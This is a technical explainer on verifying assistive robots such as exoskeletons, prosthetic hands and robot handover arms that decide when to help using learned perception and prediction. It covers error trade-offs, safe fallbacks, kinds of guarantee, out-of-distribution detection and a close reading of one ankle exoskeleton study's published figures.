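# Verifying assistive robots that decide when to help from learned perception and prediction

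## How a robot decides when to help, and what can be guaranteed about it

Assistive robots help a person carry out a physical task. Some attach to the body. An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that adds torque at a joint such as the hip, ankle or elbow, and a powered prosthesis replaces part of a limb. Other robots work beside the person, such as a robotic arm that pulls a sleeve over a patient's hand or passes a cup to someone in a chair. All of them have to help at the right time, because an ankle motor that pushes at the wrong moment can trip its wearer, and a robotic arm that lets go of a cup too early drops it.

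Many assistive robots decide when to help using a learned predictor, a model fitted to data that estimates a person's present state, intent or future motion. A rule called the assistance gate turns this estimate into a decision to help, withhold help or stop. To verify such a robot, engineers have to show by proof or statistics that the gate works acceptably with everything connected to it, including the person.

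Factories long kept robots in closed workplaces away from people, so the safety argument only had to show that the isolation worked, as *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) recounts. A robot that assists people cannot be isolated from them. Guidance then being drafted for collaborative robots called for a hazard analysis of the finished hardware, software, workplace and task before deployment, which assumed that engineers could foresee every hazardous condition. That assumption fails for a robot that learns on site, because its behaviour keeps changing after the analysis. The paper therefore proposes moving part of the safety argument into operation through runtime monitoring, in which software checks a property while the robot works and blocks violations. The monitor has to check only the robot's current behaviour, not the huge number of behaviours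 it could produce. The paper also notes that the effects of contact differ so much between people that a robot might need to be calibrated for each user.

### One pass around the loop

A robot arm that hands someone a cup has all the parts of such a system. Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, built an arm of this kind and tested it with 30 rigid objects. A force sensor at the wrist measures the load on the gripper, and a depth camera above the workspace locates the person's hand. The wrist readings combine the effects of the gripper's own weight and motion with the person's push, so the perception software subtracts the gripper's share to estimate the force the person applies to the object. In robots that rely on cameras, a neural network often handles perception.

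The predictor then fits a small model to the last 200 pairs of intended gripper velocity *u* and human force *f*. At 200 samples a second, that is one second of contact. For vertical motion the model has two slopes:

*f* = *w*₁*u* when the gripper tries to move up, and *f* = *w*₂*u* when it tries to move down, plus random noise.

Each slope measures how strongly the person resists motion in one direction. Fingers touching the cup from below resist only downward motion, while a closed hand resists both upward and downward motion. The fitting method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible slopes as well as a best estimate. The range stays wide in any direction the arm has not yet tried.

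The gate checks fifty times a second whether the person could produce three forces on the object: half its weight (about 1.5 newtons for a 300-gram cup), 0.5 newtons upward, and 0.5 newtons downward. It orders a release only if, for every pair of slopes inside a 99% confidence region, the person could produce all three forces within the arm's speed limit.

If the check succeeds, the actuator opens the gripper. Otherwise the arm keeps its hold and makes a small probing movement. To choose the movement, the robot compares 11 positions within 2 centimetres above or below its current one and favours those that should narrow the range of slopes most. The person feels the movement and tightens their grip, shifts it or lets go, and the wrist sensor registers the result.

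This creates a closed loop, because the robot's action changes the person's movement and so changes the robot's next sensor readings. A predictor trained on recordings of people moving without a robot pushing them may meet unfamiliar readings once a robot starts to push. Readings that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and all others out-of-distribution. The person's behavior also changes over hours or months. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of how mathematical verification could apply to robots around people, points out that operators grow less cautious with familiarity and may give less control input as their trust grows.

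### Two errors and one threshold

Wrongful assistance happens when the robot acts but should not, for example by releasing the cup into a hand that has not closed. Wrongful withholding happens when the robot should help but fails to, or withdraws its help, for example by not letting go of the cup when it should.

Li, Shao and Hsu observed both releasing too early and holding on too long with two simpler gates. One released the object as soon as the person's force passed 1 newton in any direction. It often opened at first touch and succeeded in 67.5% of handovers. The other waited until the person carried 80% of the object's weight, with a minimum of 0.5 newtons. It dropped light objects early, held on to heavy ones until participants gave up, and succeeded in 65.0% of handovers. The gate with probing movements succeeded in 97.5%.

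Adjusting a threshold cannot remove both errors, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a predictor's readiness scores follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for people who are not ready and on 2 for people who are.

| Release above a score of | Releases to an unready person | Refusals to a ready person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
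| 3 | 0.1% | 84.1% |

Only separating the two curves better lowers both error rates. With centres 4 apart and a threshold halfway between them, each error rate falls to 2.3%. The probing movements improved the separation by revealing a difference between a touch and a grasp that was absent from the passive force reading.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *On-Demand Myoelectric Control Using Wake Gestures to Eliminate False Activations* (2024) describes a system that reads commands from muscle signals and ignores them until the user makes a special gesture. The median rate of false activations was 0.0%, but in exchange the system missed 18.9% of intended activations in one task and 24.9% in another. In interviews, participants much preferred missed activations to false ones. However, false activations had not affected 18 of the 20 participants during the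 experiment, so most were not basing that preference on recent experience of both errors.

That preference does not apply to a device that keeps someone upright. *Ground Perturbation Detection via Lower-Limb Kinematic States During Locomotion* (2024) describes a detector of disturbed steps for leg exoskeletons, where giving balance support needlessly and failing to give it when needed both carry a significant risk of injury. The search for the detector's threshold therefore favored values that kept both errors low, testing from 0.5 to 4 in steps of 0.001. In the United States, the FDA's *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Exoskeleton* (2015) lists "device stoppage" and "unintended movement" together as examples of one health risk.

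How forcefully the device acts on its decision also matters. According to *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, a review, a wrong guess about the wearer's activity can cause slightly poor support or a catastrophic loss of balance, depending on the phase of the step and how much the error changes the mechanical work the device puts in. *Data-efficient human walking speed intent identification* suggests that users may not notice a few wrong estimates if the device responds gently, and that the best compromise probably differs from user to user.

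Published accuracy figures can omit wrongful assistance, because it tends to occur in movements that the device was not built for. The lifting aid in *Using Intent Estimation and Decision Theory to Support Lifting Motions* (2023) is a hip exoskeleton that locks to support the back. One of its controllers chose whether to lock by maximising a utility score, and it issued false lock signals in every stair-walking trial. A test confined to lifting would have missed them. Only one of the studies in the systematic review *Intention Prediction for Active Upper-Limb Exoskeletons in Industrial Applications* reported false positives in detecting the intention to move. The reviewed studies averaged six participants, and none took place in the field.

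### Whether refusing is safe

When the gate blocks assistance, the robot switches to a fallback that its designers assume is harmless, such as going slack or holding still. Many safety arguments depend on this assumption. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts the Simplex architecture for machines with learned parts. In this architecture, a monitor lets a high-performance learned controller act only while certain conditions hold, and otherwise a simpler, verified controller takes over. The learned controller then doesn't have to be fully verified, but the safety of the whole system depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

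Traditional machine safety treats cutting power as the safe choice. This works for a fixed industrial arm, which comes to rest, but a walking humanoid falls over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the "fail-passive gap". The safe state for the robot in the paper is a balanced standstill, so its balancing software must keep working after the stop command. Ding and colleagues could use established methods to assess the light curtain, emergency stop and safety controller around the robot, but they could not certify the robot's own response to the stop.

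People who wear robots face a similar difficulty. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* explains that a person wearing a leg exoskeleton can fall if the motor or power supply fails, and that patients with impaired gait have limited ability to recover their balance. Some devices therefore include a "graceful collapse", which can reduce injury after a loss of power. Even the cup arm's fallback has a drawback, because the arm keeps holding the cup after a person has begun to pull it away.

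To state the requirement precisely, engineers can choose a set of safe states, such as those in which nobody falls and no joint exceeds its limits. From every state in which the gate may refuse, the fallback must keep the robot and the person inside that set. The starting state matters because a stop that works in one posture may fail in another, which is the problem behind *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026). A safety case must also show that the switch detects the hazard early enough, and examine whether the learned part and the fallback share a sensor, processor or power supply whose failure could disable both. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists these among the issues that the Simplex arrangement does not settle by itself.

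### Three kinds of guarantee

No single technique is enough to verify a person and a robot together. An early proposal by Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues, *Can You Trust Your Robotic Assistant?*, combines formal verification, simulation and trials with users. Formal verification analyses a model of the system mathematically and can examine all of the robot's possible choices, but only in a vastly simplified environment. Simulation is more realistic, but it covers only selected cases and lacks real human behaviour, which the trials supply. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* describes the same trade-off between exhaustiveness and realism. It also adds runtime monitoring and synthesis, in which software generates a controller directly from the requirements.

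Guarantees take three forms. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. A model-relative guarantee is a probability computed from a mathematical model of the robot and person, and it is only as valid as that model. A statistical guarantee is a bound on error probability, derived from sampled data under a stated sampling assumption. One way to obtain a statistical guarantee is conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to size prediction sets so that they contain the truth at a chosen rate. The choice of guarantee often depends on how engineers represent the person. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) distinguishes work that treats the human as an adversary, for worst-case analysis, from work that assumes a collaborator or an agent with uncertain behaviour.

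Each form of guarantee has to specify the property, the inputs or people it covers, the assumptions, and the permitted probability of failure. The cup arm can illustrate all three forms.

| | Worst-case | Model-relative | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The gripper opens only if all slopes in the confidence region can produce the three forces | The person's actual slopes can produce the three forces at release | The handover succeeds |
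| Coverage | Every confidence region that the software computes | People whose resistance fits the two-slope model | People and objects like those in the trial |
| Assumptions | Correct solver and code | Gaussian noise; slopes steady for a second; vertical forces suffice | Independent, representative handovers |
| Permitted failure | None | 1% per check | 6.3%, at 95% confidence |

The last entry follows from the trial, in which twelve people each took ten objects. A success rate of 97.5% therefore means 117 successes in 120 handovers. If those were an independent random sample of the handovers the arm will meet in use, three failures would support an upper bound of about 6.3% on the failure rate. The sample was not quite that, because each person contributed ten handovers and the instructions told everyone to avoid moving too quickly or forcefully after grasping. The model-relative column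 also has a known weakness. Li, Shao and Hsu warn that a strong sideways push can produce friction that the model mistakes for a grasp.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), which covers software-controlled machines in general, expresses the role of assumptions as an implication. If the model has a property, and the assumptions hold for the real system in its real environment, then the real system has that property. If an assumption fails, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the machine. The survey extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers. Of the tags assigned to them, 53.8% were for modelling and only 8.5% for sensing and perception. Explicit assumptions about human behaviour were rarer still, but the survey excluded research on human interaction, so it probably understates how often specialists in that area state them. That exclusion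 does not explain why perception assumptions were scarce. Their scarcity matters because a gate can be no more reliable than the readings it receives.

Each guarantee against wrongful assistance also needs a guarantee that the robot eventually helps when it should, because a gate that never opens would never help wrongly. Verification researchers call the first a safety property, which forbids a bad event, and the second a liveness property, which requires that a good event eventually happens. A useful specification for the cup includes both, and preferably a time limit, because releasing it after five minutes would still satisfy "eventually".

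### Per decision and per session

A small error probability per decision can become a large one over a whole interaction. The cup gate makes 50 decisions a second, so a 12-second handover contains 600. Suppose each decision has a probability of 0.001 of wrongly ordering a release. The probability of at least one wrongful release is then at most 600 × 0.001 = 0.6. This limit is the union bound, which adds the individual probabilities and holds however the errors depend on one another. If the errors are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.45.

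Independence is a poor assumption for this arm because consecutive checks share 196 of their 200 data points, so an error at one check makes an error at the next more likely. If all 600 errors occurred together, the risk for the session would be only 0.001. A risk of 0.001 per decision is therefore compatible with a session risk anywhere between 0.001 and 0.6, and engineers need either evidence about the dependence or a much stricter gate. Guaranteeing a session risk below 1% by the union bound alone requires a failure probability of at most about 1 in 60,000 per decision. The arm's 99% confidence level allows 1 in 100, which gives a union bound of 6 over 600 checks, and this is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

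The two errors also accumulate differently. The robot cannot undo a wrongful release, so one mistake in 600 checks is enough to drop the cup. A wrongful refusal lasts a fiftieth of a second unless the next check repeats it, so withholding causes harm only after a long run of refusals, like those participants encountered with heavy objects. Checking more often therefore raises the risk of wrongful assistance but gives the robot more chances to correct wrongful withholding.

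Trials usually report success per handover, which is closer to what users care about, but this rate still has to be converted into how often a user would experience a failure. At a failure rate of 2.5%, someone who takes four drinks a day from the arm would have one failed handover every ten days on average.

### Intent has no direct measurement

The rule "help only when the person wants it" is hard to verify because no sensor measures what a person wants. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, notes that formal checks give strong guarantees only when the criteria, the state estimates and the assumed dynamics accurately represent the task. When the task depends on intent, the criteria are the hardest of these to get right. Eder and colleagues give the example of a handover, in which a slow movement may warn the other person to be careful or show reluctance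 to let go. In rehabilitation, a robot should keep the patient upright and otherwise stay out of the way, but the patient may want more help than the therapy allows.

Researchers therefore use substitutes, and the simplest is an instruction. *MindEye-OmniAssist* (2025) describes an assistive arm controlled by gaze. Participants looked at a banana to signal that they wanted it picked up, or at a kettle and a cup to request pouring. The experimenters knew the right answer because participants were signalling deliberately, but people at home also look at objects they do not want. The cup trial has the same limit. It instructed every participant to take the object, so the results concern readiness to hold it and do not cover people who touch a cup they do not want.

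Observers can label less scripted behaviour. For *HEIR* (2026), a dataset of requests to robots, annotators inferred intent from speech, gaze and the visible scene. Such labels record opinions, so *Intentonomy* (2020), a dataset of intent in images, calls its labels "perceived intent". Agreement between observers gives some idea of how difficult the labelling is. In *SERUM* (2026), which concerns computer-generated descriptions of people's work rather than robots, five expert judges assessed labels for activity and intent. Their majority vote accepted 88.3% of the labels, but agreement between the judges reached only 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Measures of this type fall when nearly all answers are alike, so the low figure partly reflects the many acceptances. In the cup trial, three raters judged from video whether a hand held an object firmly, which can be seen directly,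 unlike intent, and their agreement reached 0.803 on a similar scale.

The remaining substitute for observing intent is later behaviour, since a person who climbed the stairs presumably intended to. Labels based on behaviour are hard to time precisely. In *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration*, staff marked by hand when prosthesis users changed from one kind of walking to another, and software moved each mark to the next heel contact or toe-off. Error rates fell for every participant when the researchers widened the window around each mark. This suggests that some apparent classifier errors were labelling errors, although a wider window also counts some late decisions as correct. The problem is deeper in a closed loop, because the robot's action changes the behaviour used to infer intent. If a robot arm releases a cup too early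 and the person snatches it in time, the recording shows a person holding a cup, just as it would after a well-timed release. Li, Shao and Hsu blindfolded their participants partly to reduce such rescues.

Some designers avoid having to infer intent by defining it as an action. The powered elbow brace in *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors* starts when the wearer pushes in the direction of movement with more than a set torque, which the experimenters adjusted to each person's strength and arm weight. Engineers can verify that a brace follows such a rule, but this only guarantees how it responds to torque. Someone still has to show that people who push want to move.

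Errors in the labels limit every statistical claim built on them. A gate's error rate against the person's real intent can be as high as its error rate against the labels plus the error rate of the labels themselves. If the labels were wrong 11.7% of the time, the share that the *SERUM* judges did not accept, a gate that departs from its labels once in a thousand cases could still be wrong about the person's intent in almost 12% of cases.

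## An ankle exoskeleton that switches off during unfamiliar movements

A gate can check whether the person's current movement resembles the data its predictor was trained on, which avoids having to judge intent. Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues built such a gate for a pair of motorised ankle boots (*Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*, 2025). The boots assist walking and jogging, and go slack when the wearer does anything else, such as sitting down, jumping or climbing stairs.

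The gate is needed because a learned controller commands a torque whatever its input. If a sensor fails or the wearer jumps, that torque could trip the wearer. Tourk and colleagues considered two alternatives. One is to record every movement a person might make and label the ones to assist, but there are too many. The other is to rely on the controller to generalise. An earlier controller, which estimates the torque in the wearer's own joints, mostly got the direction of that torque right in activities outside its training data, but its R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) fell as low as 0.24 in extremely dynamic ones.

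### How the detector scores a movement

The boots' basic controller estimates gait phase, the percentage of a stride completed since the heel last struck the ground. It then looks up the torque for that phase on a curve whose shape depends on the estimated speed and slope. In parallel, seven neural networks estimate gait phase for both legs. Each receives about one second (175 samples) of acceleration, rotation, ankle angle and ankle velocity readings from the two boots. The networks output the sine of the phase because it stays continuous when the phase jumps from 100% to 0% at each heel strike.

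All seven networks learned from people walking and jogging on a treadmill, so their outputs should agree on similar movements and scatter on others. The uncertainty score Ψ for a window of readings *x* measures the scatter:

Ψ(*x*) = [Var(*l*₁, …, *l*₇) + Var(*r*₁, …, *r*₇)] / 2

Here *l*₁ to *l*₇ are the seven outputs for the left leg and *r*₁ to *r*₇ those for the right. If all seven networks give 0.5 for both legs, the score is 0. If four give 0.5 and three give −0.5, it is about 0.24.

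Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than accuracy, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. The variance then stays low even though all seven are wrong. Using the sine causes a smaller problem, since it has the same value at 10% and 40% of a stride. If some networks estimated 10% and the others 40%, the variance at that moment would be zero.

A median filter then replaces each score with the median of the last 88 scores, which span about half a second, to remove brief spikes. The controller stays active while the filtered score is below a threshold, but if the score rises above it, the motors unspool and the boots offer no resistance. Tourk and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the scores on the training data so that the detector would reject 0.5% of familiar, or in-distribution, windows.

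Filtering delays the decision by 0.25 seconds when scores jump from low to high, because the median stays low until about half of the 88 values are high. A disturbance that raises the score for less time than that never switches the boots off. The networks' input window adds further delay, because it still contains some of the previous movement for a second after a change.

### Testing on recordings

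The training data came from nine people, who walked and jogged with the boots' assistance on in some trials and off in others. Tourk and colleagues tuned their designs on recordings of three people, one of whom was also in the training group. They then tested the designs on recordings of three new people and tested the best design outdoors on another three.

The main measure was the J-statistic, which is the proportion of familiar windows classified correctly plus the same proportion for unfamiliar windows, minus 1. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 0%. The second measure, AUROC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar window has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. On the recordings, the seven-network ensemble reached a J-statistic of 92.3% and an AUROC of 0.993.

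Tourk and colleagues compared it with two other architectures, including an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder should be worse at rebuilding movements unlike its training data, but rebuilding error failed to identify unfamiliar activities because many of them involved standing or sitting, which produce nearly constant signals that are easy to rebuild. The researchers therefore scored each movement by the distance between its compressed version and the compressed training data. This version reached a J-statistic of 84.9% on the recordings used for tuning, but only 58.5% on the new people.

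The other architecture was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fake walking data and a second learns to tell it from real data. The second network served as the detector. Its J-statistic was 63.0%, partly because it rejected jogging as unfamiliar even though jogging was well represented in its training data.

The researchers tried a second ensemble, which predicted the correlations between sensor channels and scored 70.9%. It needed no gait-phase labels, which are hard to collect and do not exist for movements without a stride.

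### The outdoor course

The three outdoor participants wore working exoskeleton boots around a university campus, with the whole system running at 105 cycles a second. This tested how the gate behaves when its own decisions affect the wearer, which the indoor recordings could not show. The participants climbed stairs and ramps, opened a bin with a foot pedal, stepped off curbs, skipped, jumped, squatted and hung from a railing with their feet off the ground. Only the first participant did jumping jacks, because high-impact movements caused hardware problems.

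Three observers from outside the research team labeled the movements in the videos by majority vote. They marked a movement as familiar if the person walked or jogged for two or more steps, and as unfamiliar otherwise. These labels do not show whether torque would have helped at a given moment.

Outdoors, the J-statistic fell to 74.4% and AUROC to 0.818. Accuracy was lowest on stairs, at 71.1%. All stair climbing counted as unfamiliar, so the controller was wrongly active 28.9% of the time on stairs. The steps on the course were unusually shallow, 15 centimetres high and 41 deep, with a slope of about 20 degrees. Accuracy was 88.9% on ordinary stairs with a slope of about 32 degrees, which only the second and third participants climbed. Tourk and colleagues suggest that the detector confused the shallow steps with ramps, which were in its training data.

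The detector also performed poorly when people changed activity, with a J-statistic of 30.1% within half a second of a labelled change. Some of this error is unavoidable because the exact moment of a change is hard to label. The recordings used for the earlier test contained no such changes.

### Two error rates behind one score

A J-statistic does not separate how often the boots wrongly helped from how often they wrongly withheld help. Readers can calculate both rates from the published tables, but only if they know which class the tables count as positive. Tourk and colleagues define recall as the proportion of out-of-distribution windows identified correctly, but their numbers fit the proportion of in-distribution windows identified correctly.

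The outdoor table shows this most clearly. Recall stays at 90.1% when the stairs are removed, although the stairs were all unfamiliar and the detector handled them badly. If recall were computed on unfamiliar windows, it would have risen, so it must be computed on familiar ones.

The indoor table also suggests that recall refers to familiar windows. The correlation ensemble had a recall of 99.4% and a J-statistic of 70.9%, so it classified 71.5% of the other class correctly. Unfamiliar windows made up 80.1% of that test. Overall accuracy would therefore be about 77% if recall referred to familiar windows and about 94% if it referred to unfamiliar ones, and the published accuracy is 76.9%.

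The error rates in the next two tables are calculated from the averages published by Tourk and colleagues, who do not report these rates themselves. With the familiar class as positive, wrongful withholding is 100% minus recall, and wrongful assistance is recall minus the J-statistic.

| Outdoor windows | Familiar, but boots slack | Unfamiliar, but controller active |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.9% | 15.7% |
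| All except stairs | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Away from changes of activity | 7.7% | 15.3% |
| Away from changes, except stairs | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| Within half a second of a change | 50.6% | 19.3% |

Overall, the boots were slack in about 10% of familiar windows, and the controller was active in about 16% of unfamiliar ones. A wrong push was possible in that 16%, but since the controller's torque curve varies over the stride, it does not always push when active.

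Wrongful assistance depended heavily on the route. The gap between 15.7% and 9.1% implies that stairs made up about a third of the unfamiliar windows but about 60% of the wrongful assistance. Someone who climbs shallow stairs more often than the participants did would receive wrongful assistance at a higher rate from the same boots.

When the person changed activity, the detector was much worse at starting help than at stopping it. This is probably because a window containing half of one movement and half of another resembles neither, so its score is high whichever way the person is changing. The detector therefore tends to withhold help during changes, but someone who walks in short bursts would receive little help.

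The F1 score in the paper's abstract greatly understates the decline, falling only from 90.3% indoors to 89.3% outdoors. F1 combines recall with precision, which here is the proportion of accepted windows that were really familiar. Precision improves when familiar windows are more common, and their share rose from about 20% indoors to about 57% outdoors. If the error rates had stayed at their indoor levels, F1 would have risen to about 97% outdoors.

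Two other published figures appear to be mistakes. The paper reports that 57.1% of the outdoor windows were out-of-distribution, but the outdoor precision of 88.6% fits only if 57.1% were familiar. The ensemble's reported indoor precision of 93.0% is inconsistent with its recall and F1, which imply about 85%.

### Why the threshold guarantees no error rate

The threshold was meant to reject 0.5% of familiar windows, but it rejected about 20 times that share for the outdoor participants. The same rule also missed its target indoors, by amounts that differed greatly between designs.

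| Detector, indoor recordings | J-statistic | AUROC | Familiar windows rejected | Unfamiliar windows accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait-phase ensemble | 92.3% | 0.993 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Correlation ensemble | 70.9% | 0.988 | 0.6% | 28.5% |
| Autoencoder | 58.5% | 0.909 | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GAN | 63.0% | 0.929 | 31.3% | 5.7% |

One reason is that the threshold was set using the same recordings the networks were trained on. Training pushes all seven networks towards the same correct answers on those recordings, so their outputs agree more closely there than on new data. Scores from a new walk by one of the original nine people would probably exceed the threshold more than 0.5% of the time.

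New wearers add another source of error. The training set contained many windows but only nine people. Windows from one person resemble each other, so they show how that person's scores vary but reveal little about another person's. Setting a valid threshold would require scores from people outside the training set, and the strength of the guarantee would depend on the number of those people, not the number of windows.

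Even if the 0.5% rate held exactly, it would limit only how often the exoskeleton wrongly withholds help. The threshold is chosen from familiar movements, without using the scores of unfamiliar ones. The correlation ensemble's AUROC was almost as high as the gait-phase ensemble's, so its scores separated familiar from unfamiliar movements nearly as well, but with its chosen threshold it misclassified more than a quarter of the unfamiliar windows as familiar. Choosing the threshold afterwards on the test data raised its J-statistic from 70.9% to 89.5%.

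Tourk and colleagues deliberately avoided that step so that other laboratories could set up a detector without first collecting unfamiliar movements, since no collection could represent them all. This makes the method easy to copy, but familiar data alone cannot provide a bound on wrongful assistance. They also warn that a few unusual movements in the training set could strongly affect a threshold set at such an extreme percentile.

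### How assistance changes the readings

The detector monitors the motion of the same ankles that the boots push, so the boots and their wearer form a closed loop. Tourk and colleagues point out that this feedback typically makes a controller perform worse than it did on recorded data and can cause instability.

Training on walks with and without assistance reduces the problem, because both conditions are then familiar, but it does not cover everything the gate can produce. The assisted training walks used a simple controller based on timing, whereas a gate can switch torque on and off within a few steps. If the gate wrongly switches the boots off, the wearer's next steps could become irregular, which would raise the score and keep the boots off. Feedback could also make the boots alternate between helping and going slack.

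The J-statistic fell by 17.9 points between the indoor and outdoor tests, but the outdoor trial cannot show how much of that decline came from feedback. Without stairs and changes of activity, the outdoor figure was 84.7%, only 7.6 points below the indoor one. The remaining gap could reflect feedback, but the people, terrain and labelling method also differed. To isolate feedback, researchers could send the same people round the same course twice, once with the gate controlling the boots and once with it only recording its decisions.

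### Is it safe to go slack mid-step?

When a foot is in the air, applying no torque is clearly better than a badly timed push. The detector performed best in these cases. It rarely accepted jumping, and it kept the motors from pushing while participants hung from the railing. Tourk and colleagues argue that most of its mistakes matter less, because the movements it wrongly accepts tend to resemble walking, so the torque might still be useful.

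Withdrawing torque while the foot is on the ground is riskier. The ankle normally pushes hardest just before the foot leaves the ground, and if a motor supplying part of that push suddenly stops, the calf muscles have to make up the difference immediately. A strong walker might only notice an odd step, but someone with weak calves may not have the strength to compensate, and people with impaired walking are among those who could benefit most from the device.

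The trial does not show whether withholding assistance is safe, because it measured whether the boots switched correctly, not whether anyone lost their balance. Tourk and colleagues cite earlier research in which users' trust fell when assistance unexpectedly disappeared from 2–5% of steps. They also cite work suggesting that assisting wrongly may be more harmful than withholding assistance wrongly. Neither finding shows that withholding is safe. In the outdoor trial, the boots were slack in about 10% of familiar windows, so the fallback was a regular part of ordinary walking.

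Tourk and colleagues recommend that future versions change the torque gradually. This would make the change less abrupt when the exoskeleton withdraws help by mistake, but it would also keep the exoskeleton pushing for longer when it should stop. If the torque took 0.3 seconds to fade after the filter's delay, some of it would remain for more than half a second after an unfamiliar movement began.

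A direct test of the fallback would cut torque at many points in the stride, at different speeds and slopes, and measure how well people recover. The participants would need to resemble the intended users and wear a harness. If cutting torque turned out to be safe in some phases of a step and unsafe in others, the gate might have to let the exoskeleton finish the current push before switching it off.

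### Softer help instead of a switch

Several exoskeletons from 2026 keep the motor working but reduce its influence when predictions may be wrong. *General Performance Guarantee for Human Torque Estimation-Based Task-Agnostic Assistive Exoskeleton Control* (Hoang, Berret and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a device for the shoulder and elbow. The device estimates the wearer's joint torque from muscle signals. If the estimate is below a threshold *T*, the motor adds nothing; above *T*, it aims to supply the estimate minus *T*. With a threshold of 6 newton-metres and an estimate of 10, it would aim to supply 4.

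The subtraction provides a margin for error. In this example, the assistance acts in the right direction and does not exceed the wearer's own effort as long as the true torque is at least 4 newton-metres. Hoang and colleagues call this "matched assistance" and claim that it has a probability of at least 0.89. They set *T* = 2*L*, where *L* is a calculated upper limit on the average estimation error. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, at least 89% of them are smaller than *T*.

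The bound of 0.89 depends on the assumption that the errors follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, Markov's inequality guarantees only that an error with an average size of *L* exceeds 2*L* no more than half the time, so the bound would fall to 0.5. Hoang and colleagues support their assumption with error distributions from 17 people, which were close to bell curves for their more advanced models.

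The limit on the average error holds with a chosen probability if the training samples are independent draws from the full range of the wearer's movements. In the trial with the working device, each person's model learned from three 30-second exercises of following a moving target. Successive muscle readings are not independent, and these exercises are not a random sample of the wearer's daily movements. The proof is therefore too weak to support the claim that the guarantee extends to tasks outside the training data.

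In the recordings of the 17 people, assistance was matched at least 97% of the time, but training and testing used the same kind of task. Five other people wore the working device for four new tasks. Their muscle activity averaged 8.9% lower than when the device followed their movements without helping. This is evidence that the device was useful, but it does not test the 0.89 bound.

The guarantee also covers only incorrect help, not failure to help when needed. Zero torque counts as matched, so a motor that never helped would have a perfect score. In the trial, wearers received no help when the estimate was below a threshold, which averaged 8.12 newton-metres at the shoulder and 5.76 at the elbow.

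Another way to soften assistance is to change how stiffly the device pulls the arm towards a predicted path. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Interaction Safety in Multitask Exoskeleton Control*, let a neural network choose both the path and the stiffness *K* for an elbow exoskeleton. A limiter allows the stiffness to drop instantly but restricts how fast it can rise:

d*K*/d*t* ≤ 2(*D*/*M*)*K*

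*D* and *M* are the damping and inertia that the controller imitates. The limit is needed because stiffening a stretched spring adds energy to it, and a sudden increase could jolt the arm. The proof shows that an energy-like quantity keeps shrinking, so the arm settles onto the predicted path. This rules out unstable motion but not wrong assistance, because the arm would settle just as reliably onto a wrong path.

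A later design by the same group links stiffness to uncertainty. *Whole-Body Motion Guided Reference Generation for Uncertainty-Aware Compliant Assistance* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) generates 100 possible future paths and uses their average as the target. The stiffness falls when the paths begin to spread apart, rises when they draw together, and stays the same when the spread is steady, even if it is wide. The stiffness never reaches zero, so the device always pulls at least slightly towards its prediction. The paper proves that the arm stays within a bounded distance of the target path if the force between arm and device is bounded.

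In tests on seven people who had not contributed training data, a high spread was a useful warning of tracking error. The average error was 0.07 radians (about 4 degrees) when the spread was low and 0.42 radians (about 24 degrees) when it was high. However, the tasks were the same 13 that appeared in the training data, so the tests don't show whether the spread is a useful warning during unfamiliar movements. The device also responds slowly. It updates its predictions twice a second and takes about a third of a second to compute them, so a sudden change of movement might not affect the stiffness for 0.8 seconds.

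These three designs support the arm, where a badly timed change in assistance is unlikely to make someone fall. For the legs, *ExoTraj* (2026) describes an exoskeleton that predicts the wearer's motion and optimises the torque over the whole predicted path to compensate for noise in the predictions. The optimisation relies on an approximate model of the person and device, but the resulting torque curves fitted the walking cycle. During a movement with no such cycle, a smooth torque curve could still be wrong, so a leg exoskeleton of this type may also need a detector that can turn it off.

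## Prosthesis controllers repaired until they satisfy a formal property

The ankle boots go slack when their wearer makes an unfamiliar movement, but a prosthetic hand that went slack would drop the glass it was holding. Engineers can instead correct the learned model until they can prove that its output stays acceptable on certain inputs outside its training data. Researchers have tried this on controllers for a prosthetic hand and a prosthetic ankle.

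### A grip that weakens when the user squeezes harder

Some powered prosthetic hands measure the electrical activity of the forearm muscles through the skin, and a learned model converts the readings into motor commands. *Improving Reliability of Myocontrol Using Formal Verification* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2019) studies a fault in one such controller, which uses a bracelet with eight sensors. During calibration, the user rests, makes a fist, and bends the wrist each way while the software records the signals. The software labels the resting recordings 0 and the fist recordings 1, meaning fully closed fingers, then fits a model that predicts an activation level from any set of eight readings.

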